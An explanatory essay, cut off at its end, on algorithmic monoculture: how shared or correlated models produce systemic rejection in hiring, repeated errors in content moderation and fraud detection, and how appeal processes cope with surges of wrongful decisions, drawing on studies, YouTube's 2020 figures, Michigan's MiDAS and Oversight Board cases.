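If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one no matter whom the employers choose. Peng and Garg (2023) base their reply to the worry about exclusion on this point in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*. In their model, many firms with limited places each make offers to everyone above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. Under monoculture, all firms see the same imperfect score for each applicant. Without it, each firm forms its own independent estimate.

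A shared score helps applicants on average. Anyone above the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and can take their first choice, whereas with separate estimates an applicant might get an offer only from their fifth choice. Separate estimates also favour people who can send many applications, because each one is another chance of a lucky score.

However, the shared score changes who is left without a job, and more of them are strong applicants. When many firms make separate estimates with well-behaved errors, they hire almost exclusively the strongest applicants, because if one firm underrates a strong applicant, another will probably rate that person highly. A shared score therefore gives some applicants a better chance of getting their favourite job but a worse chance of getting any job.

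Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that systemic exclusion is a weak objection to monoculture. In their example, three candidates compete for two jobs and are ranked completely at random. A given candidate is left jobless in two of the six possible rankings if the employers share one ranking, and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs if they use separate rankings, so the chance is one third either way. They add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove.

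The reply works against the claim that monoculture leaves more people unemployed, but it works less well against Creel and Hellman, who object to what happens to particular people. The calculation also covers only one round of hiring. If the same 100 people competed for 90 jobs every year, an unchanging shared model could reject the same ten each time. If chance decided each year, only about one person in a thousand would miss out three years in a row.

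### Early measurements of shared failure

Measuring systemic rejection requires a baseline, because some people will be rejected everywhere by chance even if every decision is independent. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) divided the observed rate at which every model fails the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. A ratio above 1 means the failures overlap more than they would by chance. In their experiments, training models on the same data generally raised the ratio, but building them on the same large pre-trained model had mixed effects.

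*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to commercial services that recognise speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of text. On one set of spoken digits, three companies' services failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of recordings. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on about 2.7% of recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472), but all three failed on 12.9%, nearly five times as many. Shared failures were more common than independent errors would produce on all eleven datasets.

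Improving one service did little to help the people whom every service failed. Cases that both competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the errors the service could have fixed, but only about 10% of the errors it did fix.

Neither study followed real people through actual decisions. The services also came from competing companies, so a single vendor can't explain the overlap. Applicants can face the same problem when employers use different vendors. In a hiring simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), about 20% of applicants got no interview from any of 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model.

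### Four million job applications

The first large study of real decisions, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, May 2026), uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and the software recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

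Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. The table compares these rates with a rough estimate for independent decisions, which assumes a 41.8% rejection rate for every position. The study's own baseline is more precise because it uses each position's actual rate. The last two columns come from an experiment without a shared vendor.

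| Applications per person | pymetrics: rejected everywhere | Rough estimate if independent | Experiment: rejected everywhere | Experiment's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.02% | 3.2% | 6.4% |

The 4% figure, which has attracted attention, concerns very few people. Only 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions, so about 20 of them were rejected everywhere. The 10% figure represents around 3,600 people and is much more reliable. About 84% of applicants applied to only one position, so their results can't be used to study repeated rejection. The excess over the baseline appeared at every number of applications the researchers tested, and chance could not plausibly explain it.

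These people's applications were more often linked by a reused record than by a shared model. Pymetrics stored each person's gameplay and reused it for any application in the next 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache could carry that result into every application in that period, even if each employer used its own model. Most people did not face the same model repeatedly. Different companies shared 42 of the models, but very few people applied to two companies that used the same one.

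### Replaying applicants against every model

Because the models always give the same answer to the same input, the researchers could test what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models and got results for 939 of the applicants. Even the least successful of these received recommendations from 52 models, or about 11%.

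So pymetrics had no universal blacklist, at least in this sample. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers who ran the study, describes the tools as shutting the same people out "everywhere they apply", which is accurate only for the places where those people had applied.

Few people apply to 495 jobs, however. If the least successful applicant had chosen ten models at random, they would have had about a one in three chance of being rejected by all ten. The researchers also ran a more realistic version, in which people applied only to positions that had attracted some of the same applicants as their original choices. People then needed 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. They would need still more applications to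 get a job, because a recommendation only puts an application in front of a recruiter.

### Racial disparities by position

US regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule to decide when a hiring process deserves scrutiny. It flags a process that selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group, if the gap is also statistically significant. Across all positions combined, the pymetrics models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the vendor passes overall.

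When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, however, about 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. These positions were popular, receiving 25.9% of all applications from Black people and 14.7% of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-selected group for those positions, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

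Pooling results hides this. In an example from Stanford HAI, a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The two patterns cancel out in the average, which hides the harm to Black applicants who want to work in finance. Meta's overall precision figure can hide low precision in one policy area in the same way.

Pymetrics had tried to remove such disparities from each model, and its games contain no names, addresses or other obvious clues to race. The disparities may be more extensive than the study reports, because about 60% of applicants did not give their race and the researchers left out positions with too few who did. Failing the four-fifths rule is a reason to investigate but doesn't by itself establish illegal discrimination. The researchers could not tell whether pymetrics had a fairer model that would have served the employer equally well.

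### How many of the rejections were mistakes

The study doesn't show that any particular rejection was wrong. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted job performance. Some people may have been poor candidates for every job they applied for, in which case employers who judged them accurately and separately would also have rejected them repeatedly.

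The comparison experiment can't rule this out. In it, the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications from fictional people to 108 large US companies. The rate of systemic rejection was close to the independence baseline, which Bommasani and colleagues take as a sign that the excess at pymetrics may be specific to centralised screening. But the experimenters deliberately made the résumés equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and those differences would make employers agree more often even without a shared vendor. The experiment also never sent an identical résumé to many employers, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat similar résumés with different home addresses as one person.

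A fairer baseline would allow for differences between applicants, but it is hard to construct. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, studied language models that answered the same exam questions. The models seemed to agree far more often than expected until the researchers allowed for some questions being harder than others. Most of the excess agreement then disappeared, and in some cases the models agreed slightly less often than expected.

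That adjustment can also go too far. When Jo and colleagues analysed only a group of very similar models, the models' shared mistakes made the questions look difficult, which hid the excess agreement. It appeared only after they added other kinds of models. Similarly, if researchers used pymetrics scores to decide which applicants were weak, they would mistake errors shared by all its models for real differences between applicants. They would need outside evidence, such as how similar applicants performed after other employers hired them.

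The researchers also don't know how many recommendations employers followed. They did not see final hiring decisions, and some clients sorted applicants into several tiers instead of two. Positions averaged 2,404 applications, though, so few employers could have read them all. The results may not apply to other vendors, especially those that screen résumés.

### From job applications to bans and fraud flags

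The argument about a fixed number of jobs mostly fails for enforcement. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would find work under separate algorithms than under a shared one. They set this case aside because it assumes that separate algorithms create extra jobs. But a platform typically acts on everyone whose score crosses a threshold, and it has no fixed number of accounts to hand out, so wrongly banning one user doesn't free a place for another.

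Hiring and enforcement also differ in a way that partly favours the shared model. A job applicant needs only one acceptance, while a single wrongful accusation can do serious harm. Suppose five payment companies each wrongly flag 1% of their honest customers for fraud, and the same million honest people use all five.

| | Five independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful flags | 50,000 | 50,000 |
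| People flagged at least once | about 49,000 | 10,000 |
| People flagged by all five | almost certainly none | 10,000 |

If a flag means a frozen account, the shared model is probably worse, because 10,000 people have no other company to turn to. But independent models might be worse if each flag leads to a police report, since they expose almost five times as many innocent people to an investigation. The shared model concentrates the same number of errors on fewer people, so how much harm it does depends on how much worse a fifth wrongful flag is for someone than the first.

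Applying more widely is rarely an option either. Pymetrics applicants could improve their chances by applying for 25 positions, but someone accused of fraud by a benefits agency can't take the claim to another agency. Someone who loses a Facebook account may also lose contacts who aren't on any other platform.

Creel and Hellman argue that one arbitrary rejection wrongs nobody, but they make an exception for criminal justice, where people have other rights that require good reasons. They suggest there may be another exception for people who have relied on an announced standard. A platform ban is not a criminal penalty, but an accusation of child exploitation resembles one, and a shop owner who builds a business on a platform relies on its published rules. A single baseless ban could therefore wrong someone even if no other company repeats it.

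The study's methods should transfer more easily than its percentages. A platform could count how many users had all of their last ten posts removed and compare that with the number expected from independent decisions. Users who do break the rules would inflate the count, so reviewers who hadn't seen the original decisions would first have to identify the wrongful removals. That should be easier than judging whether someone deserved a job, because reviewers can check each post against a written rule. The platform could also run a wrongly banned user's older posts through its current model to see whether the mistake was isolated or the model would keep misclassifying that user's posts.

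## Whether different models make the same mistakes

A platform worried about its model's mistakes could buy a second model from another company and remove a post only when both models flag it. This works well if the second model is usually right where the first is wrong. But language models from different companies share many mistakes, and researchers disagree about whether most of the overlap comes from similarities between the models or from the difficulty of the questions.

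### The chance that both models are wrong

If one model is wrong with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂, the chance that both are wrong about the same case is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)]

If two models' errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong on a case is p₁p₂, the product of their error rates. Otherwise, the covariance of their errors is added to that product. This covariance is between two models' errors on one case, rather than one model's errors on two cases as before. Two models with 5% error rates are both wrong in 0.25% of cases if their errors are independent, and in about 2.6% if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5.

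The table applies this to a million harmless posts. Each model wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts and misses 5% of violations, and the platform removes only posts that both models flag.

| Error correlation | Harmless posts removed | Share of the first model's false positives prevented | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 50,000 | none | 5% |
| ρ = 0 | 2,500 | 95% | 9.8% |
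| ρ = 0.1 | 7,250 | 85.5% | 9.3% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 26,250 | 47.5% | 7.4% |
| ρ = 0.9 | 45,250 | 9.5% | 5.5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two models' errors nearly triples the number of harmless posts removed, compared with independent errors. Adding the second model also leaves more violations up, because a post is removed only if both models flag it. This increase is smaller when the errors are correlated, but only because the second model then changes fewer decisions.

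If two models have different error rates, ρ can't reach 1, so a moderate value can mean that their mistakes overlap heavily. For models that are wrong 5% and 1% of the time, the maximum is about 0.44. At ρ = 0.4, the weaker model would repeat 92% of the better model's mistakes, but the better model would still be right in about 82% of the cases the weaker one gets wrong.

### More than 350 models on the same questions

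In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared over 350 models, mostly using their answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair, they took the questions both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

When two models both got a question wrong on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions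 that both got wrong.

These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they are not values of ρ. Two models might rarely fail on the same question but always choose the same wrong answer when they do. On a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to remove a post, the measure would always be 100%, because there is only one wrong answer. The results are good evidence that models share misconceptions, but a platform can't use them to estimate how many wrongful removals a second model would prevent.

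Buying a model from a different company reduces shared errors only a little. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Agreement was also higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, by 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on HELM. Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judge models from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same provider.

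A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, so it can be the better choice for a second opinion even if more of its mistakes overlap with the first model's. But adding more models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, yet a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

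### Twenty employers with different models

Kim and colleagues also simulated a hiring market in which each firm used a language model to rank résumés for the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same people, and the other 75% would have got none. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been a poor fit for the job.

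The researchers then limited the number of jobs, with 60 applicants competing for one place at each of 30 firms. The results largely matched Peng and Garg's theory. When every firm used the same model, the applicants who found jobs ended up at firms they liked more, but the firms hired fewer of the people whom human raters had scored highest. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job if the firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if they all used one model.

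Firms did best when they chose among the latest models from five companies. Those models were more correlated than randomly chosen ones, but they were also more accurate, and accuracy mattered more in this market.

### Similar models or hard questions

Two models can get the same posts wrong even if they have nothing in common, because some posts are harder to judge than others. Suppose each model gets 1% of easy posts and 41% of hard posts wrong, and 90% of posts are easy. Each model's overall error rate is then 5%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both models will be wrong on about 1.7% of posts, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected from their overall error rates. An analyst who ignored difficulty would calculate ρ as about 0.3 and might wrongly blame shared training data.

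Jo and colleagues tested this explanation on the same two leaderboards, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. It estimates the chance that model j answers question i correctly as:

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, and aᵢ determines how much ability matters for each question. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the sum into a probability. The researchers scored each answer as 1 or 0, subtracted the predicted probability, and checked whether the remainders for two models were correlated. Letting dᵢ vary between questions removed most of the models' excess agreement.

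The method infers how hard each case is from the models' own answers, so it can miss the similarity within a group of similar models. Jo and colleagues showed this with 40 random forests, models that combine many decision trees, trained to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The forests shared a method and data, yet they appeared unrelated when the researchers analysed them alone. The researchers could see the similarity only after they added other types of model, whose different mistakes showed that some of the "hard" cases were hard mainly for forests.

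Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so researchers have to decide which causes of agreement they consider normal before they measure monoculture. For HELM, the test could not show whether the models were really independent or too similar for it to work. The results for the Hugging Face models were clearer. These models formed two clusters that matched their origins better than their accuracy or strengths in particular subjects, which Jo and colleagues treat as evidence of some real monoculture.

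For someone whose post has been wrongly flagged, the size of the overlap matters more than its cause. In the example with easy and hard posts, 82% of the first model's mistakes are on hard posts. Overall, the second model would repeat about 34% of the first model's mistakes, although it is wrong about only 5% of posts. If someone's dialect made all their posts hard, the second model would repeat 41% of the first model's mistakes on those posts.

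The platform needs to know why the models make the same mistakes, because the remedy depends on the cause. If they fail because a post makes sense only in context, another vendor's model will probably fail too unless it receives that context. If they fail because they were trained similarly, a differently trained model may help. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explores how to train accurate models while controlling their joint errors.

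### Moderation models that contradict each other

Equally accurate models can disagree about individual posts. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained an older, smaller kind of toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a publicly available model of the same type. On 34% of posts, at least two of these versions gave conflicting verdicts. The versions disagreed more often on posts where human annotators had also disagreed, but they sometimes disagreed on posts where the annotators were unanimous.

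This means a user's post could stay up or come down because of an arbitrarily chosen number. But the 34% figure makes the models seem less alike than they were, because it includes every post on which even one of the 35 models disagreed with the rest. On average, two models disagreed on only 8.3% of posts.

Pairs of these models also shared most of their mistakes. On ToxiGen, one of the test sets, the public model was wrong about 16.6% of posts, and pairs of retrained versions disagreed on 6.8%. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. So if the retrained versions were as accurate as the public model, each model in a pair was wrong alone on about 3.4% of posts, and both were wrong on about 13.2%. That gives a ρ of about 0.75, and the second model would have been right on only about a fifth of the posts the first got wrong.

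Products from different companies differ more. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven moderation systems and language models on more than 1.3 million sentences built from templates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 with Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, to 0.94 with Mistral's moderation service. Scores were closest for sentences containing some of the most severe slurs. The systems also had different thresholds. Mistral's service appeared to flag anything above about 0.63 and OpenAI's anything above about 0.40, so OpenAI's would flag a sentence it scored at 0.5, while Mistral's would not flag one with the same score.

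Some of these conflicts are over what counts as hate speech, and neither model is necessarily wrong, because Fasching and Lelkes deliberately left the definition to the models. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them about 0.03. The higher score would suit a platform that bans praise for hate groups, and the lower would suit one that bans only hostile language.

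Agreement was higher in a study that supplied a definition. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models posts from the social network Bluesky and the platform's descriptions of its rules. For rudeness, the models matched Bluesky's decisions on 84–91% of posts, while human moderators matched one another on 83–92%. Agreement also varied with the type of rule. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), language models labelling election posts reached a kappa of 0.75 for conspiracy theories but only 0.53 for satire.

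Even when given a definition, the models in the Bluesky study's rudeness test flagged roughly 4–9% of the posts that three human judges had all considered acceptable. In the tests for intolerance and threats, they flagged no more than about 2%. A second model would prevent many of these false positives only if the models flagged different posts, and the error rates alone don't show whether they did.

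### Misreadings that moderation models share

Language models tend to treat the word "you" as a sign of hostility. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared models' labels with those of human raters on comments from news sites. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the raters considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" or similar word and 51% of those with four or more. An individual human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups.

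All seven language models in the study, from six developers, had the same bias. When the researchers set each model to flag as many comments as the human raters did, the models flagged harmless comments with four or more such words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none. Showing the models the comment each reply answered did not eliminate the bias.

This result helps with the question Jo and colleagues left open, because the human ratings are evidence of difficulty that doesn't come from the models. People found these comments only slightly harder than others, so difficulty for people can't explain most of the models' extra mistakes. The cause might be something common in the models' training data, such as insults that address the reader directly, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

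Using two such models would do little to protect people who often reply to others. If a second model had the same error rates as Haiku and the two were otherwise independent, both would flag about 1.4% of the harmless comments without a "you", but 26% of those with four or more. The real percentages should be lower, because most platforms would use a higher threshold than Haiku's default, which flagged 22% of all comments. But the study's comparison at matched flag rates suggests that a large gap would remain.

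Shared mistakes can also fall mainly on one community. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 posts containing slurs. Members of the targeted communities had judged whether each use was derogatory or reclaimed (used with pride or affection). Results varied widely, and one system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, but all the systems did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. For the n-word, only one system agreed with the community's majority view more often than chance, with a kappa of just 0.04.

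The sample is small, with 100 posts for each slur, and some of the models are now old. WildGuard was also built mainly to check conversations with chatbots. Chance and Chang report accuracy for each system separately, so their results don't show how many posts every system got wrong. Still, a Black user whose post was misread by one system would have had a poor chance of having it read correctly by any of the others. Adding an explanation of reclaimed language to the instructions improved results for several systems but worsened them for two, so better instructions may not fix the problem either.

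Models can agree with each other on judgments that people don't share. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), models compared the quality of replies to hateful posts. OLMo 2 32B had an average agreement (kappa) of 0.39 with other language models but only 0.11 with human experts, even though it was among the models that agreed with the experts most.

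### When a second model helps

Two models can disagree on many posts and still share most of their mistakes, because the disagreements and the shared mistakes tend to occur on different posts. Suppose both models remove any post that scores above 0.80. A borderline joke scores 0.78 with one and 0.83 with the other, so a small difference in training changes the verdict. A friendly reply full of the word "you" scores 0.93 and 0.96, so both models remove it. Using a second model as a check can therefore prevent the joke from being removed, but not the reply.

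A platform can measure how often a second model repeats the first model's mistakes by running it on removals that people have found to be wrongful. If the second model would also have removed 600 out of 1,000, it would catch 40% of the first model's false positives. The platform should calculate this figure separately for each language and type of content, and the people who identify the wrongful removals should not see either model's verdict.

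The studies of shared errors compare models under ordinary conditions, but another company's model may be more useful during a sudden fault. Suppose a bad update makes the first model wrongly flag an extra 100,000 harmless posts. The update doesn't affect the second model. If that model wrongly flags 5% of those posts, requiring both to agree reduces the surge to 5,000. This protection would be weaker if the fault were in an underlying model that both companies had built on. It would disappear if the fault came after the models' verdicts, as at Discord, where a bug in the penalty code turned matches into bans.

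## How appeals perform when wrongful decisions surge

Most platforms give a decision a second review only after the penalty, when a user appeals. This can work well for scattered errors, because each appeal reaches a reviewer who has time to look at it. In a surge, there can be more appeals than reviewers can handle, so people wait weeks for the right answer. Appeals can also fail because the reviewer relies on the same model or the same faulty evidence as the first decision, in which case people may get the same wrong answer within minutes.

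### One bad day and a seven-week queue

Suppose a platform's staff can review 10,000 appeals a day and normally receive 8,000. One day, a faulty update wrongly bans many people, and 100,000 extra appeals arrive. Staff complete 10,000 of that day's 108,000 appeals, leaving a backlog of 98,000. If they work in order of arrival, the last person in the queue waits 9.8 days.

The backlog lasts much longer than that because ordinary appeals keep arriving. Staff can review only 2,000 more appeals a day than they receive, so clearing 98,000 takes 49 days. In that time, people file another 392,000 ordinary appeals, which join the back of the queue. The surge delays almost four times as many unrelated appeals as it contains.

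The table varies the example. In the last row, the platform doubles its review capacity the day after the surge.

| Ordinary appeals a day | Reviews a day | Backlog after the surge | Longest wait | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 95,000 | 9.5 days | 19 days |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 98,000 | 9.8 days | 49 days |
| 9,500 | 10,000 | 99,500 | about 10 days | 199 days |
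| 8,000 | 20,000 | 98,000 | 4.9 days | about 8 days |

The longest wait is nearly the same in the first three rows, but the time to clear the backlog ranges from under three weeks to more than six months. The clearing time depends on spare capacity, which looks like a waste of money between surges.

Delay can make a mistake permanent if the platform deletes data on a fixed schedule. If it erased a banned user's photos and messages after seven days, even with an appeal pending, staff would reach the first 70,000 people in the backlog in time and miss the other 28,000. About 112,000 ordinary appeals filed over the next two weeks would also wait more than seven days. Many of these users might still win their appeals, but their restored accounts would no longer have their photos and messages.

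Banned users risk losing their data. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) quotes Meta's refusal to the English-teaching couple in Portugal, which told them that Meta would permanently delete all their information and that they could not request another review.

People who abuse platforms can also fill the queue with little effort. Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues point out in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* that one person with a script can create hundreds of accounts a second, while human review is expensive. They would ideally require human review before a permanent ban, but only for established accounts run by a person. They also suggest considering temporary restrictions during a review or appeal. But a platform has to decide which accounts belong to real people before anyone has reviewed them. If its software has mistaken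 a person for a bot, the same mistake could deny that person a human review.

### Reviewers who repeat the first mistake

A model could decide all 100,000 extra appeals in a day, which would solve the capacity problem. But it would help wrongly banned people only if it usually corrected the first decision's errors.

If all 100,000 are innocent and the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of their appeals, independently of the first model's errors, 5,000 stay banned. If the first model and the reviewer both had 5% error rates and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, 52,500 would stay banned, by the earlier formula for joint errors. If the platform reran the same model on the same information, nearly all 100,000 would stay banned, even though all of them would have received a prompt answer.

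Human reviewers can also repeat the software's mistake, especially if they see only the information it used. A moderator who gets the post, the rule and the software's decision, but nothing from the user, has little reason to decide differently. This may have happened to Ryan, the former teacher whose ban a human moderator reportedly upheld before Meta apologised, although Meta hasn't disclosed what the moderator saw.

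Assigning a different person to the appeal removes one source of correlated error. SMEX, a digital rights organisation that works in Lebanon and the surrounding region, notes that the Oversight Board recommended in October 2025 that reviewers not hear appeals against their own decisions. Two reviewers can still make the same mistake if they work from the same badly worded instruction or incomplete record.

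A correct decision on appeal doesn't always fix the error. The Colombian police cartoon stayed in Meta's matching bank through 210 successful appeals, and Discord's software kept accounts banned after staff had cleared them.

### YouTube in spring 2020

When the Covid-19 pandemic began, YouTube had far fewer reviewers at work and let its software remove more videos without human review. In March 2020, the company warned creators that this would cause more mistaken removals and that its teams would still review appeals, but more slowly. YouTube's transparency reports give the figures for the quarters before and after the change.

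| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Overturn rate | 25% | 50% |

Removals and appeals both nearly doubled, while reinstatements nearly quadrupled. The software took over in the second half of March, so the first column includes about two weeks after the change, which makes the contrast slightly less clear.

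With fewer reviewers, YouTube chose to remove too much rather than leave up more harmful videos. It assigned extra staff to appeals. It also generally withheld strikes for videos that no person had reviewed unless it was highly confident that they broke the rules, which kept many of the mistakes from adding up to bans.

Appeals worked fairly well for the people who used them, partly because human reviewers could disagree with the software. But creators did not appeal about 11.1 million of the quarter's removals. By September 2020, YouTube was giving more of the moderation work back to people.

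### Michigan's automated fraud accusations

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud by comparing claimants' reports with employers' reports. Employers often reported earnings for a whole quarter, and the system could spread that sum evenly over the weeks. Someone who worked the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost the job could therefore seem to have earned wages while claiming benefits.

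The agency sent such people a questionnaire and gave them ten days to answer. Many never saw it because it went to an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended. If they did not reply, the system could automatically find them guilty of fraud. They then had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount and interest.

Robert Charette's 2018 account in IEEE Spectrum, *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives the results of the state's later review.

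| How the agency decided | Fraud findings | Share found wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

In total, about 44,000 of 62,784 findings (70%) were wrong. The often-cited figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated findings.

Findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often, but 44% is still an extremely high error rate for an accusation of fraud. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the staff helped. Staff may have relied on the same misleading earnings record as the software, which would explain the high rate. Asking an employer which weeks the accused person had worked would have given staff independent evidence.

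Appeals were a poor safeguard because many people missed the chance to appeal. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the 30-day appeal period had ended.

Redress took more than a decade. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, and by 2017 it had refunded about $21 million. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court allowed people to seek damages from the state, which agreed to a $20 million settlement that year. A court gave final approval in January 2024.

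### The Oversight Board's first ruling on an account ban

Until 2026, the Oversight Board could review Meta's decisions about individual posts but not about whole accounts. Meta then referred a permanent ban to the Board as a pilot. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published in June, concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face.

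The Board upheld the ban but criticised Meta for acting on the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. Most people in her position would have no such contacts.

More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Most came from users who did not understand why Meta had banned them or believed the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content when they had posted nothing of the kind. Others said that they could not appeal, or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The comments show where users think the process fails, but as the Board acknowledged, these experiences are anecdotal, and people whose appeals succeeded had less reason to write in.

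The Board set out principles for Meta and other platforms. A banned user should learn which rule they broke and what role automation played, and should still be able to see this information after losing the account. Users should be able to explain in writing why they think the decision was wrong. The Board also said that an appeal isn't effective if it sends a decision "through the same automated process" with the same inputs.

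Written reasons in an appeal can give the reviewer evidence that the first decision lacked. In a comment that the Oversight Board published with the case, a user named Yissel described losing a 15-year-old Instagram account over copyright complaints. The rights holder later withdrew the complaints, but Yissel could not get the account back. Even a careful second reviewer would probably have upheld the ban if they saw only the original complaints.

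The Board wants platforms to prioritise human review "in edge cases", especially where a single violation leads to a ban. This principle is weaker because a platform wouldn't recognise a mistake as an edge case if its model made it with confidence, so a person might never review a false accusation of child exploitation.

Meta's first response committed it to little. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that Meta welcomed the decision, noted that the Board had upheld the ban, and promised initial responses once it had reviewed the Board's suggestions. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) reports that Meta said it would respond in two months. Meta normally has to answer the Board's formal recommendations within 60 days, but the Board made none because the case was a pilot.

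Board member Michael McConnell wrote in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that many of Meta's bans are both inexplicable and unexplained. He gave Meta credit for a new AI support assistant that helps users see why Meta removed their content and how to appeal. He also noted that the Board still had no mandate to accept cases about accounts.

The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes another referral from Meta, which the Board took up on 2 December. It involves an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in future account cases. Neither case shows how Meta handles an appeal from someone it wrongly banned. The Board received no statement from the account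 holder in the first case, and the user in the second did not appeal to Meta.

### Who decides appeals at Meta

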